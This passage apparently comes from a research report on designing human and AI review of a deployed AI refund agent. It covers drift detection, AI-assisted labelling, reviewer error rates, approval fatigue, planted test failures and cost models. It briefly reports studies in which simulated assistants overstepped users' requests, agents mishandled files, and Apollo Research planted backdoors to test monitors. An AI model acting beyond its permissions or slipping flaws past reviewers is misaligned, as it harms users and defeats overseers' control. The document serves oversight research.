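Regularly spending a small share of review on unflagged actions detects large declines within weeks but is nearly useless for detecting small ones. If the retailer's failure rate rose to 0.3%, it would have almost 1,000 more failures a week than its limit allows, and 200 weekly reviews would take more than five years to confirm the rise. For larger declines, the retailer would do much better to start with 200 reviews and move the rest of its reviewers to unflagged actions when a few labels look bad, though those reviewers must be able to drop their other work at short notice.

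A decline that affects only one kind of case is harder to detect. When Li simulated a mild decline in a single topic, a test on the pooled data never detected it, even with a strong AI judge scoring 30% of all cases. Separate tests for each topic did, but they divide the same labels among topics, so detection can still be slow. Suppose headphones make up 1% of the refund agent's unflagged actions and 10% of those decisions become failures. The overall failure rate rises only to about 0.2%, so a pooled test would miss the decline. A separate test for headphones would need around 40 reviews, which would take 20 weeks at two a week.

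### Using inputs to decide when to review

Software can, at almost no cost, monitor every claim that customers send to the refund agent. A sudden change in these inputs might be a reason to review more, but it doesn't necessarily mean more failures. Cao trained a model to predict people's incomes from 2018 California census records, then tested it on records from Washington, DC, and South Dakota. Its error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC, and 27.8% in South Dakota. The inputs had shifted by similar amounts in DC and South Dakota, and slightly more in DC, where the error rate was lower.

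Cao therefore uses the inputs only to decide when to request labels, and bases the alarm on the labels. The monitor averages the inputs over blocks of a few hundred cases. When a block's inputs look unlike California's, the monitor requests a label for every case in the next block. It stops requesting labels if the inputs return to normal.

Cao compared this with other ways of choosing cases by running each method 500 times on a stream that switched from California to South Dakota. The tolerated error rate was 20.1%, and A was one million.

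| Average number of cases from the switch to an alarm | 1% of cases labelled before the switch | 0.5% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random share | 82,920 | 155,557 | 195,950 |
| More labels when past labels look bad | 4,260 | 6,800 | 16,706 |
| More labels when inputs look different | 1,156 | 1,225 | 1,293 |

The streams ended 200,000 cases after the switch, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 200,000. At a 0.2% budget, the fixed share raised no alarm in 460 of the 500 runs, so its true average delay is longer than the table shows. When every case was labelled, the average delay was 878 cases. At a 1% budget, the lower bound on the delay for monitors that rely on labels alone is about 920 cases, and the formula for a fixed share, log A divided by b × h(r), gives about 82,000. Both are useful guides here, though the adaptive monitor took between four and five times as long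 as its bound.

Input triggers do badly in two situations, and a deployed learning system can easily meet both.

In the first, failures rise while the inputs stay the same. Cao simulated this by keeping California's cases and altering some of the recorded outcomes, which raised the error rate to 27%. Because the inputs had not changed, the trigger requested labels only at its background rate, in scattered blocks. With a 0.2% budget, it failed to raise an alarm within 200,000 cases in 458 of 500 runs. The monitor that reacted to past labels raised one every time, after 18,957 cases on average. Cao's lower bound applies to every monitor in this situation, whatever inputs it watches.

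After a bad update to the refund agent, customers would send the same mixture of claims as the week before, but the agent would handle them worse. The retailer could also watch the agent's behaviour, such as the share of claims it pays, which might reveal some bad updates. But that share would stay the same if the agent started paying dishonest claims and refusing an equal number of honest ones.

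The second situation is a harmless shift. When the census stream switched to DC, where the model made fewer errors, the trigger sent more than 99.7% of cases for labelling at every budget. Cao sets the trigger's threshold to keep requests within budget on California's data, and nothing limits them afterwards. For the retailer, the Christmas season could have the same effect and create a queue of 990,000 reviews a week for staff who can do 2,000. A variant of the trigger accepts the new inputs as normal once enough labels have confirmed that the error rate is safe. It cut requests in DC to about 2% of cases, but Cao tested it only on the income data.

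Splitting the budget between the two kinds of trigger protects against the first problem. In the income experiments, this hybrid detected harmful shifts almost as fast as the input trigger did. When the inputs stayed the same, it took nearly twice as long as a monitor that spent the whole budget on reacting to labels, but it almost always raised an alarm.

No trigger helps with the part of a system's work that nobody reviews. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that releases some changes to its product after automatic tests alone and puts others through an experiment with real users. In a simulation, the tests stopped predicting real results, but only for the kind of change that the company released without an experiment. A monitor that watched the experiments detected this in 1.7% of runs. The paper proposes running experiments on some of those changes anyway,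 which corresponds to reviewing some unflagged actions.

### Adding labels from an AI model

Another way to speed up detection is to let an AI model label many more actions than people can. Its labels may be wrong, so they cannot simply replace human ones. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct them:

estimated failure rate = failure rate according to the AI on many actions + (human failure rate − AI failure rate on the actions that people also reviewed).

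Suppose an AI judge marks 0.3% of all 990,000 unflagged refund decisions as failures. Staff review a random 2,000 of these decisions and find two failures, where the judge marked six. The judge's rate on this sample is 0.2 percentage points too high, and subtracting that from 0.3% gives a corrected estimate of 0.1%. The corrected estimate is right on average even with a poor judge, as long as people review a random sample. A better judge makes the estimate more precise because it disagrees with the reviewers on fewer cases.

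Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this estimate into an anytime-valid monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step, the monitor received one case with a human label and 15 without. They tested it on an image classifier given increasingly noisy pictures and on a question-answering language model given harder questions from step 200 onwards.

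| | Failure rate crosses the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with human and AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Language model | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The AI labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. A monitor that used AI labels alone raised no alarm during the image test. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model tried and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 shortened the delay by about a third compared with human labels alone. These monitors had a generous allowance for false alarms, 25% in most of the experiments, and would take longer to raise an alarm under a stricter one.

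The monitor also tracks the average failure rate since the start, which suits a short experiment better than a system that has run for years. If the refund agent had failed on 0.1% of unflagged actions for 100 weeks and then on 1%, its average since launch would take about 12 more weeks to pass 0.2%, even if the retailer knew about every failure. The retailer would have to restart the average regularly, perhaps at each update, and allow for the extra chance of a false alarm that each restart adds.

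AI labels can also help choose which cases people review. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) budgeted human labels for 20% of cases, while three cheap AI models judged all of them. Their method uses past labels to estimate how unpredictable the human verdict is for each kind of case, and sets the probability of review in proportion to that unpredictability. When it calculates the average, it weights each human label by one over its review probability, so that the heavily reviewed cases don't count too much.

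One test estimated how often an AI model agreed with voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, compared with 1,100 for the best existing method. Across all the tests, it needed roughly 10–25% fewer human labels. Part of this reduction came from better use of the AI labels. In a simulation that isolated the choice of cases, choosing adaptively required 10% fewer human labels than choosing uniformly at random. Sending people the cases on which the AI models disagreed did markedly worse than choosing at random.

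Under this rule, about 1,770 of the refund agent's 2,000 reviews would go to unflagged actions. For a label that is either "failure" or "acceptable", the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) measures unpredictability. It is 0.4 for flagged actions and 0.032 for unflagged ones, so a flagged action should be about 13 times as likely to get a review, although it is 200 times as likely to be a failure. Unflagged actions would still receive most of the reviews because there are so many more of them. This division is the best one for measuring the agent's overall failure rate, but it is almost the reverse of the best one for catching failures this week.

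Gao and colleagues also give every case a minimum probability of review. Without that minimum, a category with no failures among its past labels would look perfectly predictable and might never get another review. Their method assumes that the population of cases doesn't change and that human labels contain no errors. With a weekly update, the first assumption can hold for at most a week. The retailer could therefore use the method to measure one version of its agent, but would need another method to detect a decline.

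An AI judge can change as well. If its provider releases a new version, the failure rate it reports may jump even though the refund agent hasn't changed. Li proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that people have labeled. Since the cases and their human labels never change, a shift in these scores must come from the judge. In tests with a real update from one Gemini model to another, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the shift in all 60 runs. People have to label the fixed set in addition to doing the random reviews.

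## How reviewers' mistakes change the result

A reviewer can approve a bad refund decision or mark a good one as a failure. Missed failures make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Good decisions marked as failures can make up much of the recorded failures, and their share grows as real failures become rarer.

### Missed failures

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of real failures they recognise among those they review. If staff review a random share b of all actions with sensitivity s, the chance that they review and recognise a given failure is b × s. If they review 0.2% of actions with 80% sensitivity, that chance is 0.16%, and they find as many failures in 2,000 reviews as perfect reviewers would in 1,600. A mistake that the refund agent keeps repeating will then happen 625 times on average before a reviewer recognises it, compared with 500 times if reviewers never missed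 one.

The same correction applies when reviewers find no failures in a sample. If the failure rate is p and reviewers catch a share s of failures, they record a failure in a share p × s of cases, so the upper bound calculated from the sample has to be divided by s. If reviewers catch 80% of failures, 500 clean reviews give an upper bound of 0.75%, compared with 0.6% for perfect reviewers. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% then requires 3,750 clean reviews instead of 3,000. If reviewers catch only 30% of failures, it requires 10,000, which would occupy the entire staff for five weeks.

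Dividing by s assumes that every failure has the same chance of being noticed. But an average of 80% could mean that reviewers always catch four common kinds of failure and never catch a fifth, such as a well-forged receipt. In that case, finding no failures in a sample is no evidence that forged receipts are rare.

### Good actions recorded as failures

Suppose staff review 100,000 randomly drawn unflagged actions, of which 100 are failures. With a sensitivity of 80%, they recognise 80 of the failures. If they also mistake 1% of the 99,900 good actions for failures, they record another 999. Only 80 of the 1,079 recorded failures, about 7%, are real. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share to only 9%, because nearly all the errors are good actions recorded as failures.

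An agent trained on these labels would mostly be punished for following the policy. The harm depends on which good decisions the reviewers mark as wrong. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if reviewers tend to reject unusual but valid claims, the agent will learn to refuse them.

The same reviewers' failure labels are much more reliable on flagged actions, 20% of which are failures. In 2,000 flagged actions, they would record 320 real failures and 16 false ones, so 95% of the recorded failures would be real.

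False positives also distort measurement. If f is the share of good actions that reviewers condemn, then

recorded failure rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

For unflagged actions this comes to 1.08%, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. The retailer can estimate the true rate with p = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f), but only if it knows f very precisely. If it took f to be 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate a failure rate of 0.23%, and if it took f to be 1.1%, the estimate would be below zero. False positives can also hide a decline in the system's performance. When the update that accepted edited photographs raised the true rate tenfold, to 1%, the recorded rate would have risen by only two-thirds, to 1.79%.

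### What a second reader changes

A second reader can remove most of the false failures or find more of the real ones, depending on what the retailer asks that person to read. The table assumes that all readers have 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement for 100,000 actions | Real failures recorded, out of 100 | Good actions recorded as failures | Share of recorded failures that are real | Readings |
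|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80 | 999 | 7% | 100,000 |
| A second reader checks recorded failures, and both must agree | 64 | 10 | 86% | about 101,100 |
| Two readers see everything, and either can record a failure | 96 | 1,988 | 5% | 200,000 |
| Two readers see everything, and a third settles disagreements | 90 | 30 | 75% | about 202,000 |

For training labels, it is worth having someone check the recorded failures. This adds 1% to the work and makes most of the labels correct, though it loses 16 real failures. Finding failures the first reader missed takes far more work, because someone has to reread everything the first reader passed.

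Two people often make the same mistakes, especially if the policy is ambiguous or the evidence is well forged. A second reader who receives only cases that the first reader recorded as failures also knows what the first one decided. The retailer can prevent this by mixing in some cases that the first reader passed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not improve detection; only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, did.

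Agreement between readers doesn't show that they review well. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. On the refund agent's unflagged actions, they would also be right 99.9% of the time while catching none of the errors (a sensitivity of zero).

### Why people miss rare faults

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

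People seem to miss rare targets mainly because rarity changes how they decide. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items hardly changed. Telling people after every trial whether they were right made them even less willing, probably because almost all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. The size of the effect at the refund agent's 0.1% is uncertain, because few studies tested target rates below 1% and smaller studies found bigger effects, which may indicate publication bias.

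Judging a refund is also more like deciding whether a borderline case belongs in a category than like looking for a gun in a suitcase. When people categorise things, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they had previously left out. Refund reviewers who rarely see a bad decision, and never learn whether they judged correctly, might therefore start rejecting decisions they used to pass. The false-positive rate would then rise as the agent improved.

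*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises vigilance research showing that people watching for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises that the signal in the classic experiments appears only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A refund record also stays on the screen, so the vigilance findings apply more directly to someone watching an agent work live than to someone reviewing refund records.

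Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is a separate problem. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms helps readers when it is accurate, but *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that misses and false alarms both increase when it fails. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* notes that this over-reliance is particularly strong when the marks are there from the start, and weaker when they appear after the reader has made an initial decision. An agent's decision is also a machine's suggestion, which is another reason for reviewers to judge the claim before they see what the agent decided.

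### People overseeing AI agents

Recent experiments with AI agents have found that reviewers miss many faults even when faults are common. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the code was correct, in a third it had a defect that made a visible check fail, and in a third it had a silent defect that passed every check. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still missed 43 of 71 silent defects (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

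Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%. People spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), although some of the extra time presumably went into repairs. Visible failures seem to have made participants more alert only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The last figure comes from just six people.

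*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

Approving an agent's requests one at a time is an even weaker form of review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 oversteps, or 40%, and took about eight seconds per decision. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, so the 40% may overstate how often participants missed an overstep. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only one in five let it announce publicly that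 the user was travelling.

Reviewers who approve many requests can start to do so out of habit, which developers call approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test with dangerous commands, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (14%) and an automatic classifier stopped 89%, according to the website Hyrax. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used its comparison to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

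Badly designed approval requests contribute to reviewers' mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

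Approvals given out of habit also make poor labels. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An operator who trains the agent to treat every approved action as acceptable would also be training it on actions that reviewers approved only because they were tired or rushed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight.

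### Testing reviewers with inserted failures

The retailer can measure its reviewers' false positives fairly easily by asking an expert to re-examine the 22 or so failures they record in 2,000 unflagged reviews. Missed failures are much harder to count, because those 2,000 cases contain only about two real failures, and any that the reviewers missed are somewhere among the nearly 2,000 cases they passed.

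The usual solution is to insert known failures into the cases under review. If the retailer put 100 of them into a week's 2,000 reviews and staff found 80, it could say with 95% confidence that the staff's sensitivity to such cases was between 71% and 87%. This would use 5% of the review capacity. The retailer would have to keep the inserted cases out of both the failure estimates and the training data.

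Airports and clinical laboratories already do this. Threat image projection adds a fictitious weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who detects it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Clinical laboratories there must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

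Inserted failures can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes, and scattered extra trials with known targets through the task. In one of the experiments, detection of the real targets rose from 68% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Feedback was apparently not essential. The extra targets seem to work by making people expect targets more often and by drawing their eyes towards similar shapes.

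The improvement didn't extend to a target that the researchers never inserted. So a retailer that tests its staff only with forged receipts may make them better at spotting forged receipts but not edited photographs. Inserting known cases also isn't always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

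*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies report a miss rate of this kind. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of a company's internal AI agents. The company would report the share that got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. Apollo has tested some companies' monitors this way, but according to the paper, nobody has run or published a comparable test of human reviewers.

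Such a test would probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of test cases can add to the error. Past failures are the easiest source of realistic cases, but the archive contains only failures that somebody noticed, so reviewers can score well on them and still often miss the kinds that have always escaped notice. Test results are therefore best treated as an upper estimate of sensitivity, unless the testers also invent new kinds of failure and keep them hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

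### AI as a first reader

An AI model can read every action and pass the suspicious ones to people. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on research papers with 90 planted mistakes, and the checker found 60% of them. Suppose a checker that caught the same share of failures read all 990,000 unflagged refund decisions and wrongly marked 1% of the good ones as suspicious. It would mark about 10,500 decisions, of which nearly 6% would be failures. Staff who reviewed 2,000 of the marked decisions would recognise about 90 failures, compared with one or two if they reviewed 2,000 chosen at random.

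The drawback is that people no longer see the other 40% of failures. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% together miss only 8%, provided that both examine every case and their mistakes are independent. If the AI also missed every hazard the person missed, the pair would miss 20%. If the person sees only the cases the AI has marked, the pair catches 60% × 80% = 48%, less than the 80% the person would catch alone in the cases they have time to read.

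Studies have found that people and AI models share some mistakes but not others. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that both missed masses more than any other type of breast cancer, at about 41% of misses, but people missed calcifications more often than AI did. AI models also miss different errors from one another. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, though Litvak did not count false positives. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where information had been deleted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, whereas Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

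A first reader may have more in common with the system it checks than with a human reviewer. If the refund agent and its first reader use the same underlying model, a photograph that fools one may fool the other. The retailer could use a different model, or several, but it would still need people to look at cases that no model marked. At the leading AI companies, people read only a tiny fraction of the agents' transcripts, mostly ones that AI monitors have selected.

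Another option is to let the AI read second. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this with 22 readers. AI replaced the second of two human readers, and people settled disagreements. Sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) were no worse, within the study's margin, than with two human readers. Because a person still read every scan, the AI did not determine which scans people saw. This protection is lost when a system takes a million actions a week, because people can't review them all.

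At that scale, the retailer can again split its reviews between marked and random cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated such a combination for American food-assistance payments. When people checked only the AI's flags, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target if the AI flagged all detectable errors, and 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When people also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag, the number fell from 27 to 25.

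## How much review is worth its cost

The retailer has to decide how many actions to review and how long to spend on each. Reviewing more actions reveals a bad update sooner, and reviewers miss fewer failures when they spend longer on each action, but both use the same staff hours. The right balance depends on how much harm a failure does.

### How many actions to review

Random review costs money every week and mainly helps by shortening the time a bad update stays in use. The simple model below compares this cost and benefit for the refund agent. It is an illustration and does not come from a published source.

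- N is the number of unflagged actions a week, here rounded to 1,000,000, and b is the share that staff review at random.
- c is the cost of one review.
- Λ is the number of harmful changes a week, such as updates that make the agent worse.
- K is the number of reviews it takes to notice one of these changes.
- r is the failure rate that a harmful change adds, and h is the harm that each failure does.

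If staff review a share b, they need K/b actions to go by before they have K reviews. Each of those actions does r·h of harm on average, so

weekly cost = c·b·N + Λ·(K/b)·r·h.

The first term grows in proportion to b and the second shrinks in proportion to it. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

b* = √(ΛKrh / (cN)).

Suppose a review costs $5, a failure costs $20, and one harmful change a week raises the failure rate by one percentage point. Let K be 300, which by the rule of three gives staff a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the added failures. Then b* is 0.35%, or about 3,460 reviews a week.

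| Random reviews a week | Actions before staff notice a harmful change | Cost of reviews | Harm before then | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,500,000 | $1,000 | $300,000 | $301,000 |
| 2,000 | 150,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 3,460 | 87,000 | $17,300 | $17,300 | $34,600 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | $50,000 | $6,000 | $56,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | $5,000,000 | $60 | about $5,000,000 |

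Reviewing half or twice the optimal number of actions raises the total cost by only 25%, so the retailer can get a fairly good answer from rough inputs. An input that is wrong by a factor of four also shifts the answer by only a factor of two, because the formula takes a square root.

If K is about 3/r, the best number of reviews doesn't depend on the size of the decline, because a change that adds twice as many failures does harm twice as fast but takes half as long to notice. This stops being true for small declines, which are hard to tell from the agent's ordinary failures. The 3/r estimate also assumes that fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable. Under the stricter limit on false alarms used earlier to calculate detection delays, K would be about 2,000 and the best number of reviews about 8,900 a week.

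The number of reviews, b*·N, grows with the square root of N. If the retailer's volume rose from one million to four million actions a week, it would need about 6,930 reviews, twice as many as before, and the share of actions reviewed would fall to 0.17%. A shop with 10,000 actions a week would need about 346 reviews, or 3.5% of its actions, so no single percentage can suit every operator. The share falls as volume grows because one bad update affects all the extra actions in the same way, so the same K reviews reveal it. If the retailer grew by adding countries, each with its own policy and its own ways to go wrong, Λ would grow with N and the share would stay the same.

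Manufacturers have long used a square-root rule of this kind to decide how much stock to order at a time. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) credits Duncan with the first cost model, in 1956, for the charts that factories use to monitor production. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply Duncan's logic to AI agents that people evaluate in batches. To find the best interval between batches when sampling error is small, they divide twice the cost of a batch by the product of the agent's drift rate and a weight for how much uncertainty about the agent costs, then take the square root. An agent that drifts four times as fast needs evaluation twice as often.

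One study estimated the drift rate for an agent that interviews job applicants, using 2,611 interviews that people had scored between March and August 2026. After about five weeks without new scores, uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the effect of its biggest deliberate update. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden changes. The study also had no figures for the cost of a batch of scores or the cost of uncertainty, so it could not calculate the best interval between batches.

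### Too little review can create more work

The retailer's agent keeps running whatever the reviews show. A stricter operator might let software act alone only while recent reviews show that it is safe. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated this rule on historical payment records. Software could approve a group of payments only if random reviews showed, with high confidence, that at most 2% were fraudulent. Staff handled all other payments.

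In a stream of about 3,000 online payments a day, with labels arriving three days late, human work first fell and then rose as random review increased.

| Payments drawn for random review | All payments that people had to look at |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5%, there was too little evidence to approve as many payments automatically, so more went to staff. Above 10%, the random reviews took up most of the time. On two other datasets, with no delay in the labels, a 20% share required the least work. These shares are far above 0.35%, partly because the streams are small and partly because Deng requires proof of safety for each group of payments.

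Old evidence is also less useful when the fraud rate may have risen since it was collected. In the payment data, software could handle 84% of cases when Deng assumed that the rate stayed constant. That share fell to 53% when Deng assumed the rate could rise each day by 1% of the permitted limit, and to 5% when it could rise by 2.5% of the limit. An operator who expects rapid drift can therefore automate few cases under this rule, even with the same number of reviews.

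### Where the square-root model fails

The model uses an average harm per failure, which makes no sense for an action that could ruin the business, such as a bulk refund of the past year's orders. Actions like that still need approval beforehand, whatever the value of b.

Λ is also hard to know, because the retailer learns how often updates do harm mainly from the reviews it is trying to budget for. When Λ is uncertain, it is better to review too much than too little. If the retailer expected one harmful update a year, it would do about 480 reviews a week. If harmful updates came every week instead, its total cost would be about $127,000 a week, $93,000 above the optimum. If it planned for weekly harm and harm came only once a year, it would waste about $13,000 a week.

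Reviewing a fixed share is also wasteful because staff can review more after a first bad sign. If a harmful change adds 1% to the failure rate, reviewers find the first added failure after 100 reviews on average. If the retailer then immediately reviewed another 200 recent actions, routine reviews would only need to find that first failure. K would fall from 300 to 100, and the best number of routine reviews would fall from 3,460 to 2,000 a week. Those reviews would cost $10,000, and the harm before the first sign would cost another $10,000. Follow-up searches would add $3,000, since the two ordinary failures found in a normal week would also trigger them. Each hour staff took to finish the search after a harmful change would add about $1,200 of harm, so this approach is cheaper than a fixed share if the search takes less than about ten hours.

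Late labels slow the response to drift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested a controller that switches to a cautious mode, with more auditing, when it detects signs of drift. Delaying the labels by 100 time steps hardly affected detection, which took 21 steps instead of 20. But recovery took 78 steps instead of 54, because the controller had to wait longer for evidence that it could safely leave the cautious mode.

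The model also assumes that the retailer can act as soon as it notices a problem, for example by restoring last week's version of the agent. If it could correct the agent only at the next weekly update, finding the fault on Tuesday instead of Friday would save nothing. Zhang and Esposito prove more generally that evaluation has no value, however accurate, if it cannot change what anyone repairs. The retailer should therefore budget for reviews and repairs together.

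K also depends on the reviewers. If they recognise 80% of failures, K rises from 300 to 375 and the best number of reviews rises to about 3,870. Changes of reviewer can do more damage than a steady miss rate. Two of the interviewing agent's reviewers gave scores that differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches. When the stricter one joined, the average score stayed almost flat, although the agent was improving. Some of the review budget has to go towards having several people score the same cases from the same period, so that the effect of a new reviewer can be separated from a new fault.

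### Whether checking one action pays for itself

A review may also prevent the failure it finds, if it comes before the money leaves or the retailer can recover it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for this benefit alone, for software that reads figures from documents. Review has the lower expected cost only if

chance of an error > chance of an error after review + cost of a review / loss from an error.

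If a review costs $5 and a failure costs $20, the last term is 25%. Only 20% of the refund agent's flagged actions are failures, so even a perfect reviewer would save an average of $4 per review, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing flagged actions saves money only if a failure costs more than $25. Only 0.1% of unflagged actions are failures, so reviewing them just to catch those failures would save money only if a failure cost more than $5,000.

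The rule leaves out the value of preventing later failures, which is nearly all the value of random review. An operator who applied the rule to each action separately would stop reviewing unflagged actions.

### How carefully to check

So far, a review has had a fixed price, but a reviewer can glance at a record or study it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice for a person checking a draft by an AI system, such as a page of figures from company accounts. Everything is in minutes of work, and some of the letters have new meanings:

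- q is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error found during checking.
- c is now the time that an error costs later if nobody finds it.

In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. That minute is worth spending only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, which means that checking pays only when the error rate is above

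q† = κ/(c − R).

In Lijo's worked example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes ten hours if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error, q, is above a threshold, q†, of 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the chance of an error remaining undetected falls exponentially with checking time, the best checking time above that threshold is κ·ln(q/q†), where κ is the five minutes needed to find an error.

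| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time per draft | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

The last column stays at 0.85% because a sensible reviewer stops once the remaining risk reaches the threshold, whatever the initial risk. A better AI model therefore saves review time at first but leaves the number of errors in finished work unchanged. Errors fall only when the model becomes so good that checking is no longer worth the time. An operator can reduce errors sooner by making checking easier, for example by having the system show its sources. Easier checking lowers κ and therefore the threshold.

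The exact figures depend on the exponential assumption. With two other detection curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate. If the reviewer stops at the first error found instead of reading for a set time, slightly more errors get through as drafts improve, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are.

Before anyone stops checking drafts, they need evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. To be 95% confident of this, they must check 352 drafts and find no errors. For a deployed learning system, all 352 should come from the version in use.

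Reviewers lose more time by underestimating the error rate than by overestimating it. Suppose a reviewer thinks that errors are ten times rarer than they are, and the true rate is above 8.5%. The reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra errors cause a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who thinks that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only seven minutes, by checking too long. If only the time spent reviewing were measured, the overconfident reviewer would look more productive.

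Lijo's rule concerns the draft being reviewed, whereas random review of the refund agent is meant to reveal a decline. Quick reviews can be slightly more efficient for that purpose. Suppose a reviewer earns $25 an hour and spends two minutes opening a record and ten looking for a fault that takes five minutes to find on average. This $5 review catches 86% of failures. In the square-root model, cutting the search to about four minutes and doing 80% more reviews would lower the total cost by about 11%, even though each review would catch only 54% of failures. But the saving is probably not worth it, because a hurried reviewer might never recognise the hardest failures and would produce worse labels for training.

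### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, whose beliefs about the error rate are easy to set. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs with nine figures from company accounts, and the experimenter planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then checked the briefs with a tool that looked up one line of the accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

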